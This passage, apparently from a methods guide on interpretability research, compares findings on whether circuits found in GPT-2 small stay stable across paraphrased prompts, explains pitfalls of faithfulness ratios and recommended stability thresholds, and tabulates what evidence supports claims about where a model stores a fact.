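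Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since a task can have endlessly many wordings. In GPT-2 small, they found that sentence patterns for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues, however, found fairly stable circuits when they paraphrased their prompts, with an average index of 0.799. A difference in method may partly explain this, since Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets before choosing a circuit, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

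Wu and colleagues also think that some variation in faithfulness between prompts looks alarming but is harmless. If changing the prompt moves the full model's score by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the faithfulness ratio is 5, even though the two changes differ by only 0.04. Reporting the difference alongside the ratio makes such cases visible.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits with 100 connections each have an overlap of 0.8 when they share about 89 connections. They also recommend repeating the analysis with other reasonable settings and with stronger and weaker corruptions, and disclosing any result that appears under only one combination.

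### Matching a claim to its evidence

Claims about a located site range from the modest to the ambitious, and evidence for one kind often does little to support the next.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| This token matters | The score changes when the researcher replaces the token, with several kinds of replacement and together with any other mention of the same fact | A high attention weight |
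| This layer carries it | Patches in both directions have the predicted effects on new prompts, and beat random changes and shuffled donors | An accurate probe, or an average over mixed prompts |
| This is where it is stored | Disabling these weights removes the fact in several wordings but spares similar facts, and equal damage elsewhere does not | A high tracing score, or a successful edit |
| Changing it will fix the behaviour | The change itself works on new prompts without harming other abilities, and does better than equally well-trained changes at other sites | Any evidence about location alone |
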